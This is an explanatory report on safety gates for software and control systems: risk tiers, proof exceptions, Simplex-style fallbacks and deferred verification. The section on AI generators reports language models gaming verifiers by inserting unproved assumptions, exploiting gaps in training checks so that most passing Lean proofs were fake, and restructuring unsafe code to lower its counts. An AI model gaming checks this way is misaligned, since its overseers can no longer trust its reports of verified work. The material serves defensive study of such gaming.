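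MCAS shows why repeating the old assessment may not be enough. Boeing's pilots evaluated the more powerful version, but according to the NTSB, the company's simulator tests never reproduced the alerts that would accompany a sensor failure. The NTSB recommended that manufacturers consider all the alerts a crew might face, and that the FAA develop better methods for testing assumptions about pilots. The Technical Advisory Board (2022), which reviewed the MCAS redesign, discussed the hazard analysis with Boeing. As a result, Boeing documented how its assessments of the whole aircraft and of individual systems fitted together, and how a separate analysis of component failures verified them.

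Another defence is to have someone other than the designers set the tier. The Joint Authorities panel recommended that manufacturers have a safety team that is independent of the designers and has authority to influence the design. The inspector general found in 2021 that the process and structure under which Boeing staff acted for the FAA did not ensure they were independent enough. HSToday reported that when the FAA recertified the aircraft, it decided itself whether the design changes met its rules instead of delegating those decisions to Boeing.

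A company can still influence an assessor that is formally independent of it. Senate Commerce Committee staff concluded that Boeing had "inappropriately influenced" the FAA's simulator tests of pilots' reaction times during recertification. An outside assessor therefore needs to control the evidence as well as the final decision.

For software, the gate could calculate the tier itself by tracing everything a change could affect and applying the strict check if that included, for example, payments. The unused payment procedure would go into the strict tier as soon as the agent submitted it, however the agent described it. The calculation should over-approximate, as a sound checker does, so that its errors send harmless work to the strict tier. People would still have to list what counts as dangerous.

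The same logic supports giving doubtful cases the strict check. If the company is unsure about 500 of its 9,500 light-tier changes and checks them all strictly, the average wait rises from 2.45 to 3.9 minutes, still far below 30. If the two misclassified changes are among the 500, this prevents an expected loss of €1 million. At Boeing, the same rule would have favoured classifying a wrong activation as catastrophic after the 2012 tests. That would probably have made reliance on one sensor unacceptable, because FAA guidance quoted by the House committee does not allow a single failure to have catastrophic results, although the guidance was written for another category of aircraft. However, if too many cases count as doubtful, the company loses the time that tiering was meant to save.

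The company can also audit the light tier by giving some of its changes the strict check. The 737 MAX case is not direct evidence about such audits, but the inspector general criticised the FAA for not yet using a risk-based approach to overseeing Boeing's delegated staff. Random audits are poor at catching rare mistakes. If the company audits 5% of the light tier, its chance of finding at least one of the two dangerous changes is only about 10%. Over 50 batches, it would expect to find five of the 100 dangerous changes, enough to reveal that it is misclassifying changes but too few to prevent most of the harm.

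Targeted audits could do better. Suppose developers or agents had argued 100 of the changes, including both dangerous ones, down from the strict tier. Auditing all 100 would take 50 hours of checking time and find both. Auditing them before they took effect would prevent the harm, and arguing for a lower tier would no longer save any waiting.

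## Allowing recorded exceptions inside a strict checker

Risk tiers do not help a developer whose work belongs in the strict tier but contains a step the checker cannot prove safe. Without a way past that step, the developer has to abandon the work or stop using the checker. Many designers therefore build in recorded exceptions, which let the checker skip one marked claim and still check everything else.

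No checker can verify everything an operating system does, because the system has to control hardware and call code written in other languages, and its own source code doesn't establish how a chip or an outside library will behave. For this reason, *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) calls a ban on exceptions to Rust's checks "not workable" for operating systems. *TLA-Verus* (Strelbytska, Mészáros and colleagues, 2026) gives the same reason for the exceptions in Verus and other proof tools. These exceptions let programmers state trusted facts about hardware, libraries and the environment.

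Developers may also prefer an exception to a bypass if it loses them less time. In the earlier bypass example, fixing a rejected change takes two hours, while bypassing the gate is equivalent to losing 27 minutes. Suppose an exception takes 10 minutes to write and justify, and carries the same expected harm as a bypass, equivalent to another 10 minutes. The total of 20 minutes is the lowest of the three, and the checker still examines the rest of the change. But an exception is also much quicker than the two-hour fix, so the developer has a reason to use it even when the code could be proved safe.

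### What each tool stops checking

The markers differ in how much checking they switch off and how easily an auditor can find them. SPARK, in the last row, is a version of the Ada language for safety-critical software.

| Tool and marker | What the checker stops proving | What it still proves | How an auditor lists the uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rust: `unsafe` block | That certain risky operations in the block are safe, such as following a raw memory address | That the code obeys Rust's other rules, inside the block and outside it | Search for the keyword, or set the compiler to reject it |
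| Dafny: `assume` statement | The stated claim | Everything else, treating the claim as true | Run `dafny audit` |
| Lean: `sorry` or a declared axiom | The statement in question | Every other step, treating the statement as true | Run `#print axioms` on a theorem |
| SPARK: justified check | One check that the tool could not prove | All the other checks | Read the summary, which counts justified checks separately |

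An `unsafe` block leaves most of Rust's checks on, though Vander Stoep notes that many people do not realise this. SPARK requires more explanation than the other tools. To make an exception, the programmer has to label the unproved check as a false alarm or as intentional, and write down a reason.

Dafny also has an `expect` statement, whose condition the verifier assumes is true and the program tests at run time. *Verified but Vacuous* (2026) points out that a program can therefore pass verification by relying on expectations that nobody has proved. If an expectation is false, the program stops. That is safer than continuing on a false assumption, but it may be unacceptable in systems such as flight control.

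Lean's audit command is especially useful because it traces everything a theorem relies on. A theorem may look complete while a lemma several steps away contains `sorry`, which makes Lean accept a statement without proof. The command reports any such `sorry` as an axiom called `sorryAx`. Some axioms are normal. Lean's reference manual describes three that are important in ordinary mathematics, so an auditor looks for any others. In an example from lean-ja, a Japanese guide to Lean, the proof that every statement is either true or false uses all three.

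### How one false assumption can prove everything

An earlier edition of Lean's manual warns that false axioms undermine the foundations of proofs. A few lines from an online shop show why:

```
total = 120
assume total is at most 100
prove that the refund is at most the total
prove that the refund is more than the total
```

The assumption might date from when the shop sold nothing above €100. To prove a claim, the verifier looks for a case in which all the known facts hold and the claim fails. No number is both equal to 120 and at most 100, so the verifier finds no such case for either claim and approves both, although they contradict each other. It would also approve any other claim at this point, including that the program never deletes a customer's files.

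The shortest version is `assume(false)`, which assumes a contradiction. Strelbytska and colleagues explain that if a Verus proof contains this line, Verus can report zero errors without having proved anything about the program.

Other false assumptions do less damage. If a developer assumes that every payment arrives within a day, the assumption might not contradict anything else in the program. The verifier can then still find errors that would occur even with prompt payments, but its proofs don't cover a payment that takes a week.

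### What the Android figures show

Android routinely uses exceptions to Rust's checks. About 4% of its roughly 5 million lines of Rust are inside `unsafe` blocks. Vander Stoep compared Rust and C++ changes of similar size that Google made to Android. The Rust changes needed about 20% fewer revisions and about 25% less time in code review. Developers rolled back medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ ones.

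The difference in security was much larger. Google had found one potential memory-safety vulnerability in its Rust code, or 0.2 per million lines, compared with a historical rate of about 1,000 per million for C and C++. The vulnerability was in `unsafe` code in an image library called CrabbyAVIF, and Google fixed it before public release.

If `unsafe` Rust were as dangerous as C++, its 200,000 lines would contain about 200 vulnerabilities. Vander Stoep is not certain why the actual number is so much lower, but suggests three likely reasons: most of Rust's checks still apply, programmers keep `unsafe` code behind safe interfaces, and reviewers pay it extra attention.

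One vulnerability is a small basis for an estimate, but chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap. If Rust code averaged five vulnerabilities per 5 million lines, a sample of that size would contain one or none only about 4% of the time, and even an average of five would be 1,000 times lower than the rate for C and C++. A more serious problem is that much of the Rust code is new, so some of its vulnerabilities may still be undiscovered, while researchers and attackers have had many years to find bugs in C and C++.

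The review and rollback figures have a different weakness, because nobody assigned the work at random. Many of the developers work in both languages, which makes the comparison fairer, but teams may have chosen Rust for new, self-contained components and kept C++ for older code that is harder to change safely. Some of the difference could therefore come from the type of work.

Google also compared Rust with C++, rather than comparing Rust with and without `unsafe`. The figures show that a strict checker with exceptions can coexist with fast development, but not how many developers would leave Rust if Google banned the exceptions. Even a few would matter, because if a ban moved just 1% of the Rust code back to C++, the historical rate implies about 50 vulnerabilities in those 50,000 lines.

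### Keeping exceptions exceptional

Critics worry that exceptions accumulate. Each one seems reasonable when a developer writes it, and afterwards nobody has much reason to replace it with a proof. After a few years, the most important properties may rest on assumptions.

In a small example from *Fewer Assumptions by Design* (2026), researchers wrote a Verus proof by hand for a linked list, a chain of items in which each item records where its neighbours are. The proof was a first exercise in using Verus and contained nine `assume` statements. These covered whether every item could still be reached after an operation changed the list, which is much of what makes a linked list correct. An auditor therefore needs to know what the assumptions cover as well as how many there are.

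Exceptions might accumulate less if each one is visible in the program's text, local, owned by a named person, counted, and given an expiry date. Each of these conditions helps but has a weakness.

An audit tool needs more than a keyword search to find exceptions, because code can disguise them. Strelbytska and colleagues give examples of code that imports Verus's `admit` command as `shh`, or hides `assume(false)` inside a macro, a shorthand that the compiler later expands. The checker itself can also fail to report an exception. Before version 4.20.0, a bug in Lean could suppress the usual warning about `sorry`, and *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) found at least three supposed proofs by the AI system DeepSeek-Prover-V2 that had benefited from the bug.

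The compiler can help keep exceptions local. *HEIMDALL* (Dasu, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses language models to translate eBPF programs from C into Rust. The compiler rejects any `unsafe` block that contains more than one unsafe operation or lacks a written explanation, so a reviewer can judge each exception separately.

The results also show that counting unsafe operations can be misleading. Translations by GPT-5.4 averaged 6 to 9 unsafe operations, while those by other models averaged 18 to 30. GPT-5.4 often put an unsafe operation inside one procedure and called that procedure wherever it was needed. Ten reads of the kernel's memory then counted as one unsafe operation instead of ten, although the program behaved the same way. This gives the auditor fewer places to examine, but a team could use it to meet a target for reducing exceptions without making the program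 safer.

The markers in Rust, Dafny and Lean have no built-in field for an owner or an expiry date. A team can put both in a comment next to the exception and have the gate reject exceptions that lack them or have expired. Suppose a team adds 10 exceptions a month, each lasting six months, and renews half of those that expire. The total levels off at 10 × 6 × 2 = 120. If the team renews nine out of ten, the total levels off at 10 × 6 × 10 = 600, as many as it would accumulate in five years without expiry dates. The dates therefore help only if owners remove expired exceptions instead of renewing them.

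Some exceptions will always be necessary, because no proof can establish how a hardware device behaves. For these, the expiry date should prompt the owner to check that the assumption is still true. The gate should block only changes that rely on an expired exception. Blocking everyone's work because one colleague missed a date would give the whole team a new reason to bypass the gate.

### Why AI generators need a stricter rule

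These conditions assume that writing an exception takes some effort and that its owner cares about being responsible for it. An AI system can write one in seconds. If training rewards the system only for passing the checker, an exception earns the same reward as a proof.

*Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems by Scaling Up* (2026) gives an example in Verus. A language model had to prove that a program correctly reports whether every number in a list is below a limit. The program was correct, but instead of proving it, the model inserted a line just before the program returns true that assumes every number is below the limit. Verus would have accepted the same line in a program that skipped the first number.

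Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how common fake proofs can become in *LongCat-Flash-Prover*. They were training a model to write Lean proofs when its success rate suddenly jumped. The training system checked only that Lean accepted the file and that the theorem had not changed, and the model had learned to exploit gaps in those checks by altering the material around the theorem. It used several kinds of tricks, including unproved assumptions.

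The researchers added a stricter check, resumed training from about where the jump began, and tested both versions of the model on 1,024 problems.

| Model | Proofs that passed the old checks | Proofs that also passed the stricter check |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with the old checks | 999 (97.6%) | 286 (27.9%) |
| Trained with the stricter check | 702 (68.6%) | 499 (48.7%) |

About 71% of the first model's apparent successes were fake. The stricter check cut that share to 29% and led to many more valid proofs, presumably because the model could no longer earn its reward by cheating.

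Builders of automated pipelines therefore usually forbid new exceptions or screen for them. *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), which tests whether language models can write verified programs, screens their output for `assume(false)` and `sorry`. *SeVerus* (Silva, Afonso and colleagues, 2026) rejects any unproved assumption in the target program or its dependencies. It uses `assume(false)` only to mark the gaps that an AI agent has to fill with proofs.

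A total ban would also remove exceptions that people had approved for good reasons. Strelbytska and colleagues avoid this by comparing the agent's file with the original and rejecting only new exceptions. A gate could use the same method to let people grant exceptions and stop the generator from adding its own.

*AXLE* (2026) describes a tool for Lean that rejects `sorry` and every axiom except the three standard ones. Checking axioms also catches less obvious exceptions, such as proofs that use `native_decide`. This command settles a question by running compiled code, so the proof is valid only if the compiler is correct, and Lean records this dependence as an extra axiom. To save time, AXLE's tool assumes that Lean's core checker has already examined everything in the file, so a file that uses Lean's advanced features to insert an unchecked statement could get past it. Other tools are stricter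 but slower, so a gate's owner has to weigh the added latency against the risk.

Banning exceptions could make the gate reject a lot of correct work if generators cannot find the missing proofs. Recent results suggest this is becoming less of a problem. In *VeruSAGE-Bench* (2025), which forbids new assumptions, Claude Opus 4.5 proved 94% of 849 tasks from real software projects, averaging about 15 minutes and $14 per task. In tests by Silva and colleagues, GPT-6 Sol rebuilt the proofs of 52 out of 60 results without the original supporting lemmas, on a budget of $5 per attempt. All eight failures were among the longest proofs. People had already verified the software used in both sets of tasks, so the proofs were known to exist. With new code, an agent may spend its whole budget looking for a proof that does not exist.

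Banning `unsafe` code is impractical for the programs that Dasu and colleagues translate, because even ordinary operations such as reading the kernel's memory require it. Their pipeline instead searches each translation for forbidden patterns, such as reinterpreting data as a different type without a check or ignoring an error. In one case, Claude Opus 4.6 used `unsafe` code to copy a flaw from the original C program that leaked information from earlier events, and both the Rust compiler and the kernel's verifier accepted the translation.

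The researchers compared 510 translations, some by ordinary coding agents and some by versions of their pipeline. All 510 compiled, and 471 passed the kernel's verifier, but only 373 (73%) satisfied the safety policy. The policy is a handwritten list of patterns, so it can miss kinds of dangerous code that its authors did not anticipate.

In a larger test, the pipeline's translations of 102 programs still contained an average of 18.3 permitted unsafe operations each, or almost 1,900 in total. Having a named person approve each one would bring back much of the friction. It may be more practical for a person to own each rule that permits a type of unsafe operation, and to review the rule whenever someone finds a bug it let through.

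## Replacing an unsafe action with a safe one instead of blocking

An exception lets a developer proceed with a step that the checker cannot prove safe, but somebody has to write and approve it. There is no time for this when controlling a moving car or a power grid, so a gate that rejects a control signal has to replace it with a fallback, a simpler action known to be safe. The backup policy in Dalrymple's 2024 thesis is an example.

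A fallback may also give people less reason to bypass a gate. In the earlier bypass example, the developer loses two hours to each rejection. Suppose the gate instead keeps the old version of the rejected part and releases the rest of the change if it can prove the combination safe, and the developer loses only 30 minutes. With the same rejection rate, complying then takes 10 + 0.2 × 30 = 16 minutes on average, compared with 27 for a bypass.

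### Switching while recovery is still possible

The best-known design of this kind is the Simplex architecture, which Seto, Krogh, Sha and Chutinan presented in 1998 as a safe way to upgrade control software while a system is running. It uses a switch to choose between a capable but unverified controller, which could be an AI system, and a simpler, verified fallback controller. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes a Simplex layer for cars, drones and robots that use large AI models.

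The switch has to act before anything goes wrong, while the fallback can still prevent it. Engineers first work out the recoverable set, which contains every state from which the fallback can keep the system safe. The switch then follows one rule:

admit the proposed action only if every state it could lead to by the next check is in the recoverable set; otherwise, use the fallback.

A system that starts in the recoverable set stays in it. An admitted action keeps the system inside by definition, and the fallback can keep it safe starting from any state in the set. This holds however the capable controller works, so engineers can replace that controller without repeating the proof.

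Braking is a simple example. A car travels at speed v towards a stationary obstacle, its fallback brakes at a rate a, and the brakes take effect t seconds after the switch triggers them. The fallback must take over while the distance to the obstacle is still at least

v × t + v² ÷ (2 × a).

At 20 m/s, with 5 m/s² of braking and a delay of 0.1 seconds, the car needs 2 + 40 = 42 m to stop. If the switch runs only every half second, the car can travel 10 m between checks. The switch must then act whenever the distance at a check is below 52 m, because holding the speed would leave less than 42 m at the next check.

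The guarantee depends on accurate numbers. If the road is wet and the car can brake at only 2.5 m/s², it needs 82 m to stop. If the fallback takes over 42 m from the obstacle, the car would hit it at about 14 m/s, or 51 km/h. The trusted base therefore includes the braking rate and the sensors that measure speed and distance.

### Making the smallest safe change

Simplex hands over control completely, even if a small correction would be enough. A safety filter instead looks for the safe action closest to the one proposed. If the controller proposes u₀ in state x, the filter solves

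minimise ‖u − u₀‖² over all actions u, subject to next(x, u) being in the safe set,

where next(x, u) is the state that follows and the safe set contains only states from which the system can stay safe. If the proposal is already safe, the filter leaves it alone.

Suppose the car is 50 m from the obstacle and the AI system proposes holding its speed at 20 m/s. The car would be 40 m away at the next check, which is too close, so a Simplex switch would brake at the full 5 m/s². A filter whose commands take effect immediately would brake at only 0.93 m/s² for the next half second, the gentlest braking that still leaves enough room to stop. If the obstacle has not moved by then, the filter must brake at about 4.9 m/s². If it has moved away, the passengers will barely have noticed the braking.

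Many filters define the safe set with a control barrier function, h, which is positive inside the set and zero at its edge. For the car, h could be the distance to the obstacle minus the stopping distance, which is 50 − 42 = 8 m here. The filter then requires

rate of change of h ≥ −γ × h,

where the designer chooses γ. With γ at 0.5 per second, the margin may shrink by at most 4 m/s when it is 8 m, and by at most 0.5 m/s when it is 1 m. At the edge it may not shrink at all. A larger γ lets the controller approach the edge faster, so the filter intervenes later but more sharply.

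Shields apply the same idea to reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error. Suppose a warehouse robot uses one unit of charge per square and must never run out of power away from its charger. It has 6 units left and is 5 squares from the charger. Moving one square farther away would leave it with 5 units and 6 squares to go, so the shield replaces that move with a safe one or removes it from the robot's options. This protects the robot during training, when it tries many actions largely at random. However, an agent trained behind a shield may never learn to avoid the actions the shield replaces, so it could be dangerous if the shield is removed.

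### The F-16's ground collision system

The US Air Force has used this kind of fallback on its F-16 fighters since 2014. Pilots sometimes fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground because they are disoriented, distracted or unconscious from the forces of a tight turn. Such crashes caused 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, according to Air Force Magazine.

The Air Force had already tried six systems that warned pilots of collisions with the ground. Amy Burns, who managed the replacement programme at the Air Force Research Laboratory, told the magazine that the accident rate per flight hour had not changed. The warnings often came so early that they annoyed pilots, who ignored them or switched the systems off. Warnings also cannot help an unconscious pilot.

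The replacement, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), works much like Simplex, with the pilot as the unverified controller. Auto GCAS continually predicts the path the aircraft would take if it began a recovery now, and compares it with a digital map of the terrain. If recovery is about to become impossible, the system takes control, rolls the wings level, pulls up at five times the force of gravity, and returns control to the pilot.

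Its designers gave it three requirements in order of priority, which Shapiro, in *Point of Recovery*, sets out:

1. Do no harm. The system must not put the aircraft or pilot in danger, for example by exceeding the aircraft's limits.
2. Do not interfere. Pilots must be able to fly low, use weapons and fly in close formation without needless interventions.
3. Prevent collisions.

*The Ground Collision Avoidance System*, the FAA VAIL Project's guide to building an open-source version, puts preventing collisions last among the system's priorities, even though that is its purpose. The guide explains that pilots switch off a system that constantly interferes, and then it protects nobody. If the system cannot determine whether its information is reliable or the danger is real, it does nothing.

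To find out what counted as interference, the developers had pilots fly towards the ground at various angles and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable. According to Burns, the pilots did not want to get closer than about 1.5 seconds to impact. The developers set the system to act when only 0.25 to 0.8 seconds of reaction time remained. An alert pilot would normally have pulled up by then, so a takeover was unlikely to interrupt anything deliberate.

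Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, surveyed and interviewed 15 test pilots who had worked with Auto GCAS. The pilots trusted it mainly because it avoided false alarms. They also valued its reliability in tests, its use of a manoeuvre they already knew, and two arrows on the display that moved together as a takeover approached. The pilots became much more willing to accept the system once the developers had dealt with the pilots' worries about interference.

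This study of test pilots was small, and Mark Skoog of NASA, who co-wrote it, had long campaigned for the technology. It measured attitudes, not how often pilots switched the system off, which they can still do. But its main finding fits both the history of the earlier warnings and the account from Service to America Medals, an awards programme. According to that account, pilots at first feared nuisance alerts and did not want to give up control. The system saved its first life a few weeks after installation, which changed many minds.

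Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026) reports that the head of the company's Israeli division repeated those figures as a minimum in December 2026, when announcing that Israel's F-16s would get the system. The Air Force Research Laboratory's undated page *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives the official count as 12 pilots and 11 aircraft. Both pilot counts exceed the 10 lives that the Air Force had expected to save over the F-16 fleet's remaining service, as Shapiro reported.

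These rescues do not show how much the ranking contributed, because the developers made the response automatic, which helps even an unconscious pilot, at the same time as they reduced needless interventions. The automatic response would probably have saved some pilots on its own, though only those who had left the system on.

The ranking also means that Auto GCAS is not a sound gate. The developers designed it to prevent up to 98% of the kinds of crashes that had happened before, and accepted that it would miss the rest. If it misses 2% and pilots never switch it off, a system that missed nothing but interfered more would save more pilots only if they had switched it off in less than 2% of the crashes it could prevent.

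### The cost of switching too early

An over-cautious switch lowers performance by using the fallback controller when it isn't needed. Suppose an AI system that runs a delivery fleet completes 100 deliveries an hour and its fallback completes 40. If the fallback is in charge 5% of the time, the fleet averages 97 deliveries an hour. At 50% it averages 70, and the owner has a strong reason to remove the switch.

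The same thing can happen in the bypass example, where complying took 16 minutes with the 30-minute fallback. If an overly conservative switch rejects 60% of changes instead of 20%, complying takes 10 + 0.6 × 30 = 28 minutes, and the developer again has reason to bypass the gate.

A ground collision system for light aircraft shows how often a safety system can take control without need. *Analysis of the Ground Collision Avoidance System* (Hook, Urban et al., 2025) tested a NASA design in more than 60,000 simulated situations, and it protected the aircraft in 98.5% of them. But when applied to recorded data from more than 8,000 real flights, it would have taken control unnecessarily on over 30% of them, especially near airports, where aircraft have to fly close to the ground. A pilot who flew twice a week could expect this on about 30 flights a year.

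Tuning can probably reduce nuisance activations. *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System* (LeClair, Stone and Winiecki, 2024) reports few of them when test pilots flew a system based on NASA's software, although they made only 53 flights. The paper recommends that regulators limit the rate of nuisance activations as well as the risk of unsafe behaviour.

A stronger fallback can also take over later without weakening the rule. If the car in the braking example could brake at 8 m/s² instead of 5 m/s², the fallback could take over at 27 m instead of 42 m. Better information also allows a later takeover. If the car cannot measure the road's grip, it has to assume the road is wet, so the fallback has to take over at 82 m even on a dry day.

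### What an AI agent can fall back on

An F-16 can climb and a car can usually stop to avoid a crash, but stopping a software task halfway may be worse than finishing it or never starting it. Suppose an agent is moving 10,000 customer accounts to a new database, deleting each one from the old database after copying it. If the gate stops the agent after 6,000 accounts, neither database has all of them, and the company's website may not work with either.

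A fallback is useful here only if the task is planned differently. The agent could copy every account first, leave the old database in service, and switch the website over in a single step at the end. Until that step, the fallback is to keep using the old database. The gate can enforce such a plan with the Simplex rule, admitting each step only if the system can still reach a known safe state afterwards. It would then refuse the first deletion instead of stopping the agent 6,000 deletions later.

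Many other actions have an obvious substitute. An agent can save an email as a draft instead of sending it, reserve an item without paying for it, or ask a person. These substitutes are safe only in some circumstances. If an email warns about a gas leak, for example, saving it as a draft leaves people in danger. Substitutes also create work for people, so an agent that uses them constantly brings back much of the friction of blocking. And a substitute doesn't change the agent's goal, so the agent may look for another way to reach it.

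The F-16 system's priority of doing nothing when in doubt makes sense because a trained pilot does not want to hit the ground and usually avoids it without help. An AI agent may be mistaken far more often, or may pursue something its users never wanted, so its gate should use the fallback when in doubt. This makes precise checking and a tolerable fallback more important.

### When the guarantee does not depend on the generator

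Much of the appeal of a fallback design is that a company can upgrade its AI system without repeating the safety argument. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (Wan, Xie and colleagues, September 2026) works out when this is true, with Simplex, safety filters and shields as special cases.

A common kind of gate fails their conditions because it tests each proposed action separately and has some chance of admitting an unsafe one. Retrying adds to the risk, as it does in a repair loop. If the generator proposes only unsafe actions and each independently has a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 40% after 10 attempts and 92% after 50.

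Wan and colleagues have the gate compute the whole set of permitted actions before the generator chooses one. The relevant risk is then the chance that the set contains any unsafe action. Suppose the gate's only information is that the obstacle is between 55 and 60 m away. It permits only accelerations that would be safe at every distance in that range. If the true distance is in the range, every permitted action is safe, so the generator could try 50 of them without finding an unsafe one. If the true distance is outside the range, the set may contain an unsafe action, but the number of attempts does not change the chance that it does.

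The researchers prove that, whatever the generator does,

chance of breaking the safety rule ≤ Γ + (ε₁ + … + ε_T) + η.

Here Γ is the chance that the gate's estimate of the situation is ever wrong, each ε is the chance of an error in computing one of the T permitted sets, and η is the risk left over from the design, including the fallback. If the computation is deterministic and correct, every ε is zero. In that case, with Γ at 1% and η at 0.5%, the risk for the whole run is at most 1.5%, even if someone replaces the generator halfway through with one designed to cause harm. A worse generator makes the fallback run more often but doesn't raise this bound.

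The result requires that the fallback be certified separately and that the generator can act only through the gate. It also rules out shortcuts such as skipping the check when the generator reports high confidence, because the generator could then get anything through by always reporting high confidence. The theorem covers a single gate, so an agent whose tools each have their own gate would need further analysis.

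A second theorem explains why some gates have to be over-cautious. Suppose an agent wants to delete a file, which is safe only if a backup exists, and the gate has little evidence about whether there is one. Let r be the chance of permitting the deletion when there is no backup, β the chance of not permitting it when there is, and δ a measure from 0 to 1 of how well the evidence distinguishes the two cases. Wan and colleagues prove that

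r + β + δ ≥ 1.

If δ is 0.1 and the company tolerates a 1% risk, β is at least 0.89, so the gate must refuse at least 89% of the safe deletions. A faster or better checker cannot lower this minimum using the same evidence. The company could require a backup before the agent starts, or the gate could substitute an action that is safe whether or not the deletion is, such as moving the file to an archive.

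### A test on simulated driving

*Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (Tsai and Hariri, 2026) tested a fallback on a simulated car with a faulty route planner. The planner sometimes skipped a required checkpoint, sent the car toward a restricted area or wasted so much fuel that the car could not finish. A monitor predicted the effects of each command several steps ahead. If it predicted unsafe driving or a failed mission, it replaced the command with a fallback that kept the car in its lane and slowed it down.

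In 108 runs per method, the car completed 44% of its missions with no monitor and 73% with the new one. With a Simplex system, it also completed 44%, and the system detected none of the planning faults because its specification covered only driving safety. In a smaller test with a learned driving policy, completion rose from 28% to 75%.

The remaining failures came mostly from a weak fallback. In all 30 failed runs that Tsai and Hariri examined, the fallback had taken over but could not rescue the mission, and in 24 of them the car also violated its driving-safety limits. Nobody had proved that slowing down and staying in lane would keep the car safe in dense traffic, so the system lacks the verified fallback that gives Simplex its guarantee.

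The researchers also varied how far ahead the monitor looked, and measured false rejections in separate runs without faults.

| Steps ahead | Missions completed with faults | Average fallback activations with faults | False rejections without faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 16.8 | 1% |
| 2 | 54% | 15.4 | 2% |
| 4 | 72% | 5.2 | 8% |
| 6 | 73% | 5.5 | 11% |
| 8 | 73% | 5.5 | 2% |

When the planner was faulty, looking four steps ahead instead of one cut the number of interventions by more than two-thirds, because the monitor acted before the car was in serious trouble. It also caused more false rejections when nothing was wrong, although the rate fell back to 2% at eight steps, which suggests that those figures are noisy. The car's monitor had to intervene earlier than Auto GCAS, which can wait until the last second because an F-16 has a much more powerful recovery manoeuvre.

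## Letting work proceed and verifying it afterwards

A fallback keeps a system running when an action fails its check, but every action must still wait for the check to finish. Deferred verification removes that wait by letting each action take effect, checking it afterwards, and undoing it if it fails. This is most attractive when nearly every action passes, because waiting for the check would then rarely change the outcome.

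### Comparing the cost of waiting with the cost of undoing

Checking first costs the same waiting time on every action. Deferring costs nothing when an action passes, so its average cost per action is

(chance of failure × time to undo) + (chance of irreversible harm × size of that harm).

Suppose a check takes 60 seconds, 1% of actions fail, and undoing a failed action takes 20 minutes. Deferring the check then adds an average of 0.01 × 1,200 = 12 seconds per action, compared with 60 seconds for waiting. Deferring saves time as long as fewer than 5% of actions fail.

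If one action in 1,000 also does irreversible harm equivalent to losing 100 hours (360,000 seconds) of work, the expected loss from deferring rises by 0.001 × 360,000 = 360 seconds per action, to six times the loss from waiting. With these numbers, deferring is worthwhile only if fewer than one action in 7,500 does such harm.

A gate can also use both methods. If 5% of actions could do irreversible harm and the gate can identify them, it can check those before they run and the rest afterwards. The average time lost per action is then 0.05 × 60 + 0.95 × 12 = 14.4 seconds.

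Undoing an action takes longer if other work already depends on it. If each dependent action takes another 20 minutes to undo, four of them raise the expected time lost by deferring the check from 12 seconds to 60, and deferring no longer saves time overall.

Deferring the check also helps less when the gate rejects a lot of work. In the earlier bypass example, the gate rejects 20% of changes and each repair takes two hours. If undoing a change takes another 20 minutes, deferring adds 0.2 × 140 = 28 minutes on average. That is less than the 34 minutes with an up-front check, but still more than the 27 minutes with a bypass.

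### Optimistic transactions in databases

Database designers faced a similar choice. Programs that use the same records can interfere with each other. The usual protection is a lock, which makes other programs wait until the first has finished. *On Optimistic Methods for Concurrency Control* (Kung and Robinson, 1981) pointed out that most of this waiting may be unnecessary. If two programs each pick one of 1,000 records at random, they will pick the same one about once in 1,000 times.

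Their alternative, optimistic concurrency control, lets each transaction run without locks, in up to three phases:

1. Read: the transaction reads the data it needs and makes its changes on private copies.
2. Validation: the system checks whether another transaction has meanwhile changed anything this one read.
3. Write: if there is no conflict, the private copies replace the shared data. Otherwise the transaction starts again.

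Suppose an account holds €100 and two programs each try to withdraw €80. Both read the balance and calculate that €20 will be left. The first passes validation and writes its result. The second fails because the balance it read has changed, so it starts again, finds only €20, and refuses the withdrawal.

Kung and Robinson estimated how often such conflicts would occur when programs insert entries into a large index. With 10,000 pages at the lowest level of the index, the chance that one insertion would force another to restart was below 0.07%. A transaction could still fail repeatedly, so they proposed eventually locking the whole database while it ran.

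This method is more cautious than full deferred verification, because a change must pass validation before other programs can read it. Kung and Robinson even required validation before the system returned the answer to a query. That makes sense because, unlike a change to a record, a wrong answer cannot be undone once somebody has read it.

### Who has to watch an optimistic rollup

Blockchain rollups use deferred verification to protect large sums of money. A blockchain such as Ethereum is a shared ledger maintained by many computers. A rollup processes transactions separately and regularly posts the results to Ethereum. According to L2BEAT, which tracks rollups, they held about $31 billion on 25 October 2026, almost half of it in one called Base.

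A validity rollup has to prove that each result is correct before Ethereum accepts it. An optimistic rollup posts the result without a proof, and anyone can submit evidence of an error, called a fraud proof, during a challenge period. If nobody does, the result becomes final.

Users of an optimistic rollup can trade with each other in less than a second, but withdrawing money to Ethereum has traditionally taken about a week. The delay applies to the step that would be hardest to reverse. While the money is still in the rollup, a successful challenge can cancel a false result.

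Suppose a rollup's operator posts a false result to steal $10 million. The theft succeeds unless at least one honest person recomputes the transactions, notices the theft, pays for a challenge, and gets the fraud proof onto Ethereum in time. StarkWare's *Validity Proofs vs Fraud Proofs* points out that a result is accepted if nobody challenges it. StarkWare sells validity proofs, so it has an interest in stressing this weakness.

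L2BEAT's *Stage 1 update* explains why the period is so long. Attackers who controlled most of the computers that approve Ethereum's blocks could keep a fraud proof out of those blocks. The community would need about six days to detect this and move to a version of the network without the attackers, which leaves one day for the challenge itself.

L2BEAT now accepts a five-day challenge period for rollups that are not yet fully decentralised and so already rely on some trusted people. This allows four days for network failures and one for an attacker who pays to have the fraud proof left out. A challenger may need a lot of money as well as computing power, because if the attacker were willing to spend $100 billion, the challenger would have to offer about $14 million to get the proof included within a day.

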